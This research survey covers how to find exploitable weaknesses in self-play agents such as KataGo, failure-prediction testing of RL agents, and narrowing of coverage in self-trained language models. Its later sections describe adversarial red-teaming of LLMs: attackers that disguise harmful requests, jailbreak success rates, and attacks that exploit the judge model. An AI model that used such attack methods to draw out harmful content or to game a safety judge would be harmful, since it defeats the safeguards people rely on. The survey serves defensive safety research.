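Even a good measure of rarity would raise many false alarms. Suppose that one in a million adversarially reachable positions is exploitable, and that a test flags the rarest 1% of positions, which include 90% of the exploitable ones. Among a million positions, the test flags 10,000, and on average 0.9 of these are exploitable, so only about 1 flag in 11,000 is correct.

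This is a poor success rate for a test that sounds accurate, but the test still helps. A flagged position is 90 times as likely to be exploitable as an average one. In general,

share of flags that are right = share of positions that are exploitable × share of those caught / share of positions flagged.

If the test caught 90% of exploitable positions, it could flag only 9 positions in a million for 1 flag in 10 to be correct.

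Whether 1 in 11,000 is good enough depends on what the developer does with the flags. A person could not study 11,000 Go positions, but a program might. If a long search could settle each position in a minute, one machine could check 11,000 in about eight days, compared with almost two years for the whole million.

Search is not a reliable check for the ring weakness, since KataGo can miss the right move even after a billion visits. The developer also needs a set of positions to rank that includes some exploitable ones. Self-play may not produce any, for the same reason it failed to correct the weakness.

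### Learning from earlier failures

A developer can train a second network to predict the conditions in which an agent fails, rather than assume that rare states are dangerous. But a well-trained agent rarely fails, so the network has few examples to learn from. Uesato and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, show that random testing can miss failures entirely, even when it uses as much computing power as the agent's training did. They therefore train the predictor on earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which fail more often. On two tasks, tests chosen with the predictor found a failure in 198 and 3,100 times fewer episodes than random tests.

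Biagiola and Tonella (2023) developed this approach further in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*. They trained one agent to park a car, one to make a humanoid robot walk and one to drive round a track, until each succeeded 100 times in a row. They then trained a classifier on each agent's training record to predict failure from the starting conditions alone, such as the positions of parked cars or the shape of the track.

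The classifiers were not very accurate. On held-out training episodes, their predictions of failure were right 24% of the time for parking, 62% for the humanoid and 25% for driving, and they caught 17%, 48% and 12% of the failures. They were still useful for choosing tests of the finished agents, as shown in the table, which gives the average number of failures in 100 starting conditions chosen by each method.

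| How the starting conditions were chosen | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest predicted risk among many random conditions | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Training failures, altered step by step to raise the predicted risk | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Training failures, combined and altered by a genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The second row shows how Uesato and colleagues used a predictor. The genetic algorithm found the most failures, but step-by-step changes found more varied ones. All the agents learned to handle the new conditions after some extra training, so the tests were not impossible.

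In the parking task, the researchers did not need a classifier to find failures. When they repeated the conditions that had caused failures in training, the finished agent failed in 31 cases, more than any other method found. This suggests that the agent still had many of the weaknesses of its earlier versions.

In a second experiment, Biagiola and Tonella made the training conditions easier. Old failures were then a poor guide, and repeating them made the resulting agents fail in only one or two cases. The researchers then trained a predictor on near misses as well as failures, using measurements such as how far the car had strayed from the centre of the track. The predictor found 3 failures in parking, 12 with the humanoid and 10 in driving, compared with 1, 1 and 0 for random tests. Successful episodes can therefore help predict failures if the record shows how close they came to failing.

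Such a predictor seems less likely to have found the ring weakness. If copies of KataGo seldom attack rings, self-play produces few losses or near misses of this kind. Regret-guided training has the same problem. Earlier versions of an agent may also not share its weaknesses. The weak version of KataGo, for example, increasingly resisted an early ring attack.

### Testing where the task looks difficult

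A tester can also ignore the training record and start with the conditions a person would expect to be hardest. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) combines this idea with an even spread of tests. Its method places each new test in a large gap between existing ones and gives priority to a region chosen beforehand. For Cart Pole, that region is where the cart starts far from the centre and moves fast. The method can choose tests without first observing the agent.

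They tried it on four agents that failed in only 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. The table shows the average number of tests before the first failure.

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority for difficult conditions | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |

MDPFuzz ran without its density models on the humanoid because they took about 553 seconds to analyse each test. Analysing its 2,000 preparatory tests would have taken more than 12 days.

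The new method needed 58–87% fewer tests than random testing. MDPFuzz did worse than random testing on Cart Pole, where every successful run earns the same reward, so changes in reward don't help predict failure. It did best on Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill. The failures there lay inside a region of low rewards, so the rewards led MDPFuzz towards them. The human guess was less accurate in this task because the failures were some distance from the starting point that looked hardest.

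To see where failures occur, Lin and colleagues trained more agents on the three simpler tasks, using several learning algorithms. With every algorithm, many failures formed solid blocks in the regions that looked difficult. Other failures were isolated points elsewhere, and the evenly spread tests found some of these.

Given the method's success, a coverage measure should do better than a person's guess about what is hard. But such a guess would have been little help with KataGo, because even amateurs don't find rings difficult. Spreading tests evenly is also impossible in large spaces. The humanoid's starting conditions consist of 47 numbers, and testing every combination of just two values for each would take about 140 trillion tests.

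### Drivers that make their neighbours uncertain

Epistemic uncertainty is a model's uncertainty due to lack of data. Researchers often estimate it by comparing several versions of a network, which should have learned the same thing where data are plentiful but may disagree where data are missing. This estimate is closer to what a developer wants than a count of visits, because the versions can agree about an unfamiliar state if they generalise to it the same way.

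Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, built such an estimate into self-play. They ran a single network five times on the same situation, each time with different units switched off at random. The uncertainty is the sum of two terms:

- **Value.** The first term is the standard deviation of the five estimates of how well the drive will go.
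- **Action.** The second is H(average of the five action distributions) − average of the five values of H, where the entropy H measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability.

The second term distinguishes disagreement between runs from a choice that is close within each run. If every run gives braking and steering a probability of 50% each, both parts of the term's formula equal ln 2, or 0.69, and the term is zero. If half the runs give braking a probability of 100% and the other half give steering 100%, the average distribution still has an entropy of 0.69, but each run's own distribution has an entropy of zero, so the term is 0.69.

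The training works as follows:

1. Up to 32 simulated cars share a traffic scene from a dataset by the self-driving company Waymo. One network drives them all, and an input gives each car's role.
2. Half the cars are neutral and receive rewards only for driving well.
3. The other half are probing cars. They receive an extra reward equal to the average rise in uncertainty, since the previous step, of their three nearest neighbours.
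4. The probing reward is zero for the first 750 million steps, so that the network learns to drive first. It then grows over 250 million steps and stays at full strength for the last 500 million.
5. In tests, all cars take the neutral role, and the network no longer needs to compute its uncertainty.

The reward depends on the rise in uncertainty because rewarding its level would encourage probing cars to drive up to neighbours that are already uncertain. As the neutral cars learn to cope, the probing cars have to find new ways to make them uncertain.

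The table shows how often a car reached its goal without a collision. The agents had trained only on Waymo's scenes. In the other two datasets, the network drove one car while the rest followed recorded routes.

| Dataset | Ordinary self-play | Self-play with probing cars |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 99.29% | 99.41% |
| nuPlan | 97.97% | 99.12% |
| Argoverse 2 | 78.03% | 82.39% |

On Waymo's scenes, however, the collision rate rose from 1.92% to 2.25%, and the share of drives in which cars left the road rose from 0.87% to 1.13%. (The study must count these collisions differently from its main score, since a score of 99.41% allows collisions in at most 0.59% of drives.) Switching units off during training reduced the score to 98.50% when used alone, so the gain came from the probing cars.

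Marvi and colleagues also measured a form of coverage inside the network. They reduced the network's internal memory of the situation to three dimensions, divided that space into 8,000 cells, and counted the cells the network entered during tests. The network trained with probing cars entered 35.7% of them, compared with 19.3% for the one trained by ordinary self-play. They argue that this wider coverage explains its better results on new datasets. But they compared only two training methods, so they cannot separate the effect of this coverage from other effects of the probing cars.

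The most relevant result is that uncertainty predicted failure in new scenes. The researchers sorted about 113,000 drives in 10,000 new Waymo scenes into ten equal groups by uncertainty. The share of drives that ended in a collision, off the road or short of the goal rose steadily from 1.01% in the least uncertain group to 14.96% in the most uncertain. A simple formula fitted to other scenes could convert uncertainty into a probability of failure, with an average error of about 1.4 percentage points.

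This is good evidence that disagreement can identify difficult situations, but the failures happened in ordinary traffic, where no car had trained to make another one crash. The uncertainty estimates also came from the same drives as the failures. If they include the moments before a crash, some of the relationship may reflect an accident already under way, and a ranking made in advance would be less accurate.

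An adversary might look for mistakes about which the network is certain, but a probing car gets no reward for finding them. KataGo is confident in games with rings, though different versions of its network could each be confident of a different answer about the position. But the ring attack also works against Leela Zero, a separately trained program, so networks that learn independently can share the error. Versions of one network trained on the same data seem even more likely to share it.

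The false-alarm problem would remain even if uncertainty worked equally well for exploits. Suppose that one position in a million was exploitable, and that every exploitable position fell in the most uncertain tenth. If that whole tenth were flagged, only 1 flagged position in 100,000 would be exploitable.

### How to test a coverage measure

None of these studies ranked an agent's states by coverage and then trained an adversary to check the ranking. Such a test is possible with existing methods:

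1. Freeze an agent that has no known exploit, and keep its training record.
2. Publish a program that gives any state a score for how likely it is to be exploitable, using only the agent and the record. A list of positions would be no use in Go, because an adversary's games will contain positions that are not on it.
3. Train several new adversaries from different random starting networks, each with the same computing budget. The people who train them should not see the scores.
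4. In every game that the agent loses, find its decisive mistake by a rule fixed in advance, such as the last position from which a much longer search can still win.
5. Compare the scores of these positions with those of other positions.

In step 5, the scores should separate the decisive mistakes from other positions in the same games, and from positions in games against opponents that play oddly but lose, as Gleave and colleagues' random opponent did. Comparing them only with normal games would not be enough, because almost any position from an adversary's game looks strange next to a normal one. A measure of strangeness would then seem to succeed even if it could not tell dangerous positions from harmless ones.

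The measure should also do better than simpler methods, including flagging positions at random. A measure that flags 1% of these comparison positions would flag about 1% of the decisive mistakes by luck. With five separate weaknesses, the probability of flagging at least three by luck is about 1 in 100,000. But several adversaries may find the same weakness, as all nine of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries did when they built rings, and flagging that weakness for each adversary should not count as several independent successes.

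A second comparison is with the agent's own value error, which we can estimate without a training record from the difference between the network's immediate value estimate and the result of a long search. If value error predicts exploits as well as the coverage measure does, knowing what the agent encountered in training adds nothing to the prediction. A third comparison is with a list of positions that experts expect to be difficult, an approach similar to Lin and colleagues' method.

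Researchers could first test a coverage measure in small games, where they can compute a best response exactly. They would then know which states an ideal opponent uses and how wrong the agent is in each, without depending on an adversary to find them. A measure that failed in small games would be unlikely to work in Go.

KataGo's transformer-based network would be a good subject for a larger test, since there seem to be no published attacks on it by newly trained adversaries. Testing the June 2022 version would take less work because its main weakness is already known, but researchers who know about rings could unintentionally choose a way of grouping positions that makes rings stand out.

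A further experiment would show whether the ranking is useful in practice. The developers would train two more copies of the agent for the same length of time. One copy would start some of its games from the highest-ranked states, and the other would start some from randomly chosen states. If new adversaries needed more computing power to beat the first copy than the second, the measure would have helped to remove weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited.

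## Does the same problem arise in language models trained on their own outputs?

A language model can learn from its own outputs much as KataGo learns from its own games. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed loop in which a model generates data, selects some of it, trains on the selection and repeats the process without continuing human supervision. If the model rarely produces a certain kind of answer, it has few examples of that kind to train on.

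A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The terms used for games carry over as follows:

- A state is the prompt together with the text written so far.
- An action is the next token.
- The policy is the model, which gives every possible next token a probability.
- The data are the responses that the model has sampled from itself.

Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. We can therefore calculate a density ratio for a complete response by dividing its probability under one model by its probability under another.

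In Go, an opponent has to steer the game towards a weak position over many moves, and the victim's replies can prevent this. A user of a language model types the prompt directly, so every prompt that fits into the model's input is adversarially reachable at the first move, however rare it was in training.

### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use the density ratio to measure whether a model keeps good but rare responses within reach. Let π(y|x) be the probability that a target distribution gives the response y to the prompt x, and π̂(y|x) the probability that the model gives it. The coverage profile is

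Cov_N = the probability that π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N,

for a randomly drawn prompt and a response drawn from the target. If Cov₁₀₀ is 0.05, the model makes 5% of the target's responses at least 100 times less likely than the target does. Concentrability, as the largest ratio, can be infinite because of a single missing response, while the coverage profile records how common such responses are.

N corresponds to the number of attempts in best-of-N sampling, where the model writes N responses and a reward function picks the best one. Suppose the target always gives the one correct answer. If the model gives it with probability 1/N, N attempts include it about 63% of the time, and 3N attempts about 95% of the time. If the model is 100 times less likely to give it, N attempts include it only about 1% of the time. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove more generally that with a number of attempts proportional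 to N, best-of-N sampling falls short of the target's success rate by about Cov_N, apart from constant factors. Good coverage is therefore necessary and sufficient for the method to work.

Developers usually judge a model by how well it predicts text on average, which is closely related to its KL divergence from the target. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π/π̂), and the coverage profile is how often that logarithm reaches ln N. Two models can have the same KL divergence but very different coverage, as in this example with one correct answer per prompt.

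| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 10% for every prompt | Nearly 100% for nine prompts in ten, 10⁻¹⁰ for the tenth |
| KL divergence | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Cov₁₀₀ | 0 | 0.1 |
| Success with 1 attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Success with 100 attempts | Over 99.99% | 90% |

Chen, Huang and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task where they knew the target distribution, and recorded the KL divergence, the coverage profile and the success of best-of-N sampling at many points in training. Coverage sometimes got worse while the KL divergence kept improving. The KL divergence and coverage predicted success about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N. The KL divergence also grew in proportion to the length of the problem, while coverage did not.

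Researchers generally can't estimate the coverage profile directly, because the calculation requires the target's probability for each response, and a collection of human text shows what people wrote but not how probable it was. Chen, Huang and colleagues therefore propose substitutes, such as a tournament between candidate models. They note an exception when the target is itself a model whose probabilities are available.

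Self-training comes close to this exception because the developer has both the original model and the trained one, and could sample correct responses from the original and calculate how much less likely the trained model makes them. But the result could exaggerate the loss. If the trained model makes each token in a 500-token response 1% less likely, the whole response becomes about 152 times less likely, even though the model may still give the same answer in different words.

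The coverage profile also averages over ordinary prompts. If a model cannot produce a safe response to one prompt in 10,000, the profile barely changes, but an attacker can use that prompt every time.

### How a correct answer can disappear

Many developers use reinforcement learning to train language models on maths and programming problems. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program scores each attempt by checking its answer. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common version of this method, raises the probability of attempts that scored above the average for that problem and lowers the probability of the others.

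Suppose the original model solves a problem in 2% of attempts and training cuts this to 0.01%. The chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts falls from 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%, to 1 − 0.9999⁶⁴, or about 0.6%. The trained model would need about 13,000 attempts to reach 73%.

Training can have this effect even though it rewards correct answers, because it rewards only those it samples. A solution with a probability of 2% appears in only 15% of groups of eight attempts. In the other groups every attempt fails, so GRPO gets no training signal from that problem, while updates on other problems keep changing the network. If the probability falls to 0.01%, the solution appears in fewer than one group in 1,000, and training has little chance to restore it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) analyses a simple model of this process, in which training comes to favour a wrong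 approach before it has sampled the rare correct one. It predicts the greatest losses on problems that the original language model solves occasionally.

If a model training on human text gives a response in that text a probability N times too low, its prediction error rises by ln N, and training corrects the probability. Chen, Huang and colleagues use this fact to prove that ordinary next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage. The model's own samples rarely contain the missing response, so training on them doesn't provide the same correction.

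### Does self-training reduce what a model can solve?

Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts solves a problem. Pass@1 measures reliability, and pass@k for a large k indicates which problems the model can solve at all.

In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, but that the original models solved more problems when allowed many attempts. According to *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), they found that only 0–1% of the problems in two maths tests could be solved by the trained model but not the original, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

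*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) follows the loss through training. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 maths problems, going through the set 20 times with eight attempts per problem. The table shows the average results on two harder sets of problems.

| Stage of training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
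|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After 5 passes | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 passes | 37.7% | 70.6% |

About half of the fall in pass@256 came after pass@1 had almost stopped improving. Chen, Zheng and colleagues attribute this to training on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the true success rate is probably high enough that 256 attempts would almost certainly include a correct answer. Further training cannot add much to pass@256 on that problem, but it can concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often. By the end of training, problems the model solved in seven or eight of eight attempts had 64% of the weight, up from 16%.

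Most of this narrowing seems to happen at the start of an answer. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) reports that the variety of correct solutions fell by up to 67%, and that training changed token probabilities 11 to 16 times more before the first arithmetic operation than after it. The model no longer begins certain solutions, although it may still be able to finish them. Miłosz and colleagues' chess network narrowed similarly when it settled on a single opening.

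A model's pass@256 can fall even when it has learned something new, because larger losses can hide its gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues tracked the problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Early in training, the model began to solve some of them, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems it had solved before. The gains may not be entirely new abilities. A model that solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so training may have made some rare solutions more common.

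Chen, Zheng and colleagues then updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Pass@256 rose above the original model's score on both harder sets. In such groups, training can only make the sampled wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for answers the model has not tried. (Standard GRPO ignores these groups because all the rewards are equal.)

They built this idea into a complete method and tested it on four sets of problems. On three of them, pass@256 was between 0 and 0.4 points above the original model's. On the fourth, the AIME 2025 competition, it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of only three problems out of 30. The method clearly prevents most of the loss, but the evidence that it extends the model's abilities is much weaker.

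*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can help a model get past the original model's limits, because standard training has no successful attempts to reinforce on the problems that matter most. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. It finds that reinforcement learning leaves the model's internal representations largely unchanged and mostly improves performance on easy problems. Learning hard problems can extend what the model solves, but it also makes the model forget some easy ones, so the gains show up mainly in subjects where there is little forgetting.

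How much variety a model loses also depends on the training method. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, a model that learned by imitating worked solutions kept more than twice as much variety as one trained by reinforcement learning. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) describes a method that reduces forgetting by storing varied correct answers from the original model and training on them again, much as a larger buffer would keep old games in self-play. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a method that tries random changes to the network's weights gave broader coverage than GRPO.

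The evidence that standard training narrows a model is stronger than the evidence that it adds new abilities. But Chen, Zheng and colleagues used one training set and small models, and leave open whether larger models trained on more varied problems behave the same way. A fall in pass@k also doesn't measure exploitability, because nobody in these tests chose problems to make the model fail.

### When the model marks its own answers

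A program that checks maths answers plays the same role as the rules that decide who has won a game, but some self-training loops have no such outside check. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) gave a model puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. The model had to work out who was which, then judge its own answers. Training made it favour the answers it had judged correct over those it had judged wrong.

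In the basic experiment, the training puzzles involved two or three people and the test puzzles two to eight. The table shows the accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round with the model's own verdicts | 40.7% |
| Revising answers after its own feedback | 42.2% |
| Several rounds | 44.1% |
| Easy puzzles before hard ones | 44.8% |
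| True answers | 53.3% |

The model improved by training on its own verdicts, but a gap of about 8 to 13 points remained. After one round of this self-training, a second round with true answers raised accuracy from 40.7% to 53.2% overall, and from 17.5% to 30.2% on puzzles with six to eight people. The model was therefore able to learn more than it had from self-training.

The model's verdicts are a likely cause of the gap. Qi and colleagues had the model judge each answer several times and discarded answers on which the verdicts were too evenly split. This removes some random mistakes, but the model will still reward a wrong answer that it consistently judges to be correct. The error resembles a self-protecting error in a game, where one network evaluates the position for both sides. The rules of a game would expose the error if play ever reached the position, but here the model also decides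 the result, so producing the wrong answer more often does not expose it.

A better judge can remove most of the gap. With repeated feedback and revision, a 12-billion-parameter model reached 52.8% accuracy, compared with 53.6% when it trained on true answers. Qi and colleagues measured accuracy with one attempt per puzzle, so their results do not show whether self-training reduced the variety of the model's answers.

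### Training an attacker and a defender together

In some safety training, an attacker model writes prompts intended to draw harmful content from a defender model, which tries to respond safely. As in a game, the defender learns only from the attacks it encounters.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had a single model play both roles:

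1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. It tries to make harmful requests look innocent and harmless ones look suspicious.
2. The defender responds without seeing the attacker's private reasoning.
3. A judge model decides whether the rewritten request was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the defender refused.
4. The defender earns rewards for safe responses and for refusing only harmful requests. The attacker earns rewards when the defender fails, and for keeping the original intent of the request.

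They also prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium responds safely to every prompt. The proof assumes that a refusal always earns the defender a reward of 0 and an unsafe response earns a negative reward. If some prompt led to an unsafe response, the attacker would gain by using it, and the defender would then gain by refusing. At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy, so no such prompt exists.

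The theorem applies only if training reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" means safe according to the judge. Verifying an equilibrium would require knowing how the defender responds to every possible attack. Such attacks are the kind of one-sided deviation that unilateral concentrability requires the data to cover.

Self-play made the attacker's attacks more varied. Liu and colleagues had another model sort the attacks into 35 tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attempts, while in self-play no tactic exceeded 30%. The effective number of tactics, which gives little weight to rarely used ones, was 4.6 in self-play and 1.9 against the fixed defender.

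The defender also became safer. On one set of disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded against the original 14-billion-parameter model 74% of the time. This fell to 51% after training against fixed attacks and to 37% after self-play. On a set of attacks that people had shared online, however, attacks succeeded about 10% of the time after either method. A separate attack system that adapts over several turns still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%, so the defender was far from the equilibrium in the theorem.

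In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained separate attacker and defender models in alternation and found that the variety of the attacker's attacks collapsed. The defender also improved unevenly. The success rate of attacks fell from 18.8% to 4.7% in one standard test, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% for attacks shared online. They suggest that the narrow range of attacks in training may explain the weaker result, but they did not test this by training a defender against a more varied attacker.

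Of two methods tested to encourage variety in the choice of individual tokens, one increased the variety of attacks slightly and was hard to adjust, and the other left the main strategy unchanged. An attacker can word its prompts in many ways and still use the same approach each time, just as KataGo's adversaries built many different rings.

### Does an adapting defender keep attacks varied?

Two studies from November 2026 measured how the variety of attacks changes during training. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports three runs in which both attacker and defender kept learning. After 24 attacker updates, variety had fallen to 61–63% of its starting level. The attacker's first attempt succeeded for 58–85% of the test requests, up from 0–4% before training.

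The measure, attack diversity retention, compares the attacker with its untrained version. For each of 26 harmful requests, the attacker writes eight attacks. A separate network turns each attack into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is similar for texts with similar meanings. The measure is then

average distance between attacks on the same request now / the same average before training.

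A value of 1 means that the attacks are as varied as they were at the start, and 0.5 means that they are half as far apart. (The calculation leaves out requests with too few valid attacks.)

These runs had no fixed defender for comparison. Tava (2026) added one in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* and also tried halving the attacker's learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

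| Training | Iteration 12 | Iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed defender | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Adapting defender | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Adapting defender, half the learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 |

At iteration 12, the attacker facing a fixed defender had lost half its variety, while the one facing an adapting defender had lost only about a tenth. By iteration 24, the two had lost almost equal amounts. In this experiment, the adapting defender delayed the loss but did not prevent it.

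Each row comes from a single run, so chance could account for part of the difference. The first two settings were identical until after iteration 2, but by then their scores already differed by 0.16. In the three earlier runs with an adapting defender, the scores at iteration 12 were 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70, so 0.891 was unusually high. The final value is more typical, as the earlier runs ended between 0.60 and 0.64. Attacks also became longer during training, which makes their embeddings more similar. Correcting for length raised the final scores by 0.05 to 0.14 but did not remove the decline.

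Tava attributes the narrowing to the reward, which depended only on success. From the first iteration, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general. New attacks that resembled earlier successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than the others. Late in training, more than 80% of the attacks began with the same four words, whether the defender adapted or not. These are associations, and Tava did not change the reward to test the explanation.

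An attacker needs only one weakness to beat a fixed defender, so we should expect its attacks to narrow somewhat. An adapting defender should force the attacker to look for other weaknesses, but only if it learns to resist the old attacks. In Tava's experiment, the defender hardly learned to resist them. Near the end of training, attacks succeeded 57–65% of the time against the adapting defender and 51–67% of the time against the fixed one. Each defender update took only about 12 optimisation steps, so stronger training might give a different result.

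This may explain part of the disagreement with Liu and colleagues, but the experiments also differ in several other ways. Liu and colleagues used one model for both roles, gave the attacker a varied set of requests to rewrite, and let it reason privately before each attack. Their results agree with Tava's at iteration 12, when the adapting defender preserved more variety. Longer runs under the same conditions would show whether self-play keeps that advantage.

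### Where the comparison with games weakens

Researchers have no agreed set of states for text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so almost every long prompt is new. Researchers can group prompts by tactic or by the distance between their embeddings, but the two methods can disagree about coverage. In one of Tava's earlier runs, coverage improved by the first measure because the attacker used seven broad categories of attack more evenly, but it worsened by the second because the attacks within each category became more alike.

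The rules are also less exact than in Go, which has a fixed list of legal moves and a definite winner. Here an attacker may write almost anything, and a judge model decides whether the attack succeeded. An attack may therefore exploit the judge instead of the defender, for example by drawing out a harmless response that the judge labels as harmful. Liu and colleagues still found improvements when they checked their defender with other judges, so its gains don't depend on a single judge. But because judges can be wrong, an attacker's success rate doesn't give a reliable lower bound on exploitability, whereas in Go it does. This is much less of a problem in maths when a program can check the answers.

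KataGo began with random play and learned only from its own games, so it had no other source of data on rings. But a defender model begins with human text, which contains many kinds of request, argument and deception. It may already have learned to handle situations that later self-training never includes, in which case the risk is that it forgets how to handle them.

Liu and colleagues found that self-play alone reduced a 14-billion-parameter model's win rate on a test of general instruction following from 36.9% to 21.0%. When they mixed in 30,000 ordinary examples with responses written by the original model, the win rate rose to 38.1%. But the success rate of disguised harmful requests also rose, from 27% with self-play alone to 37%.
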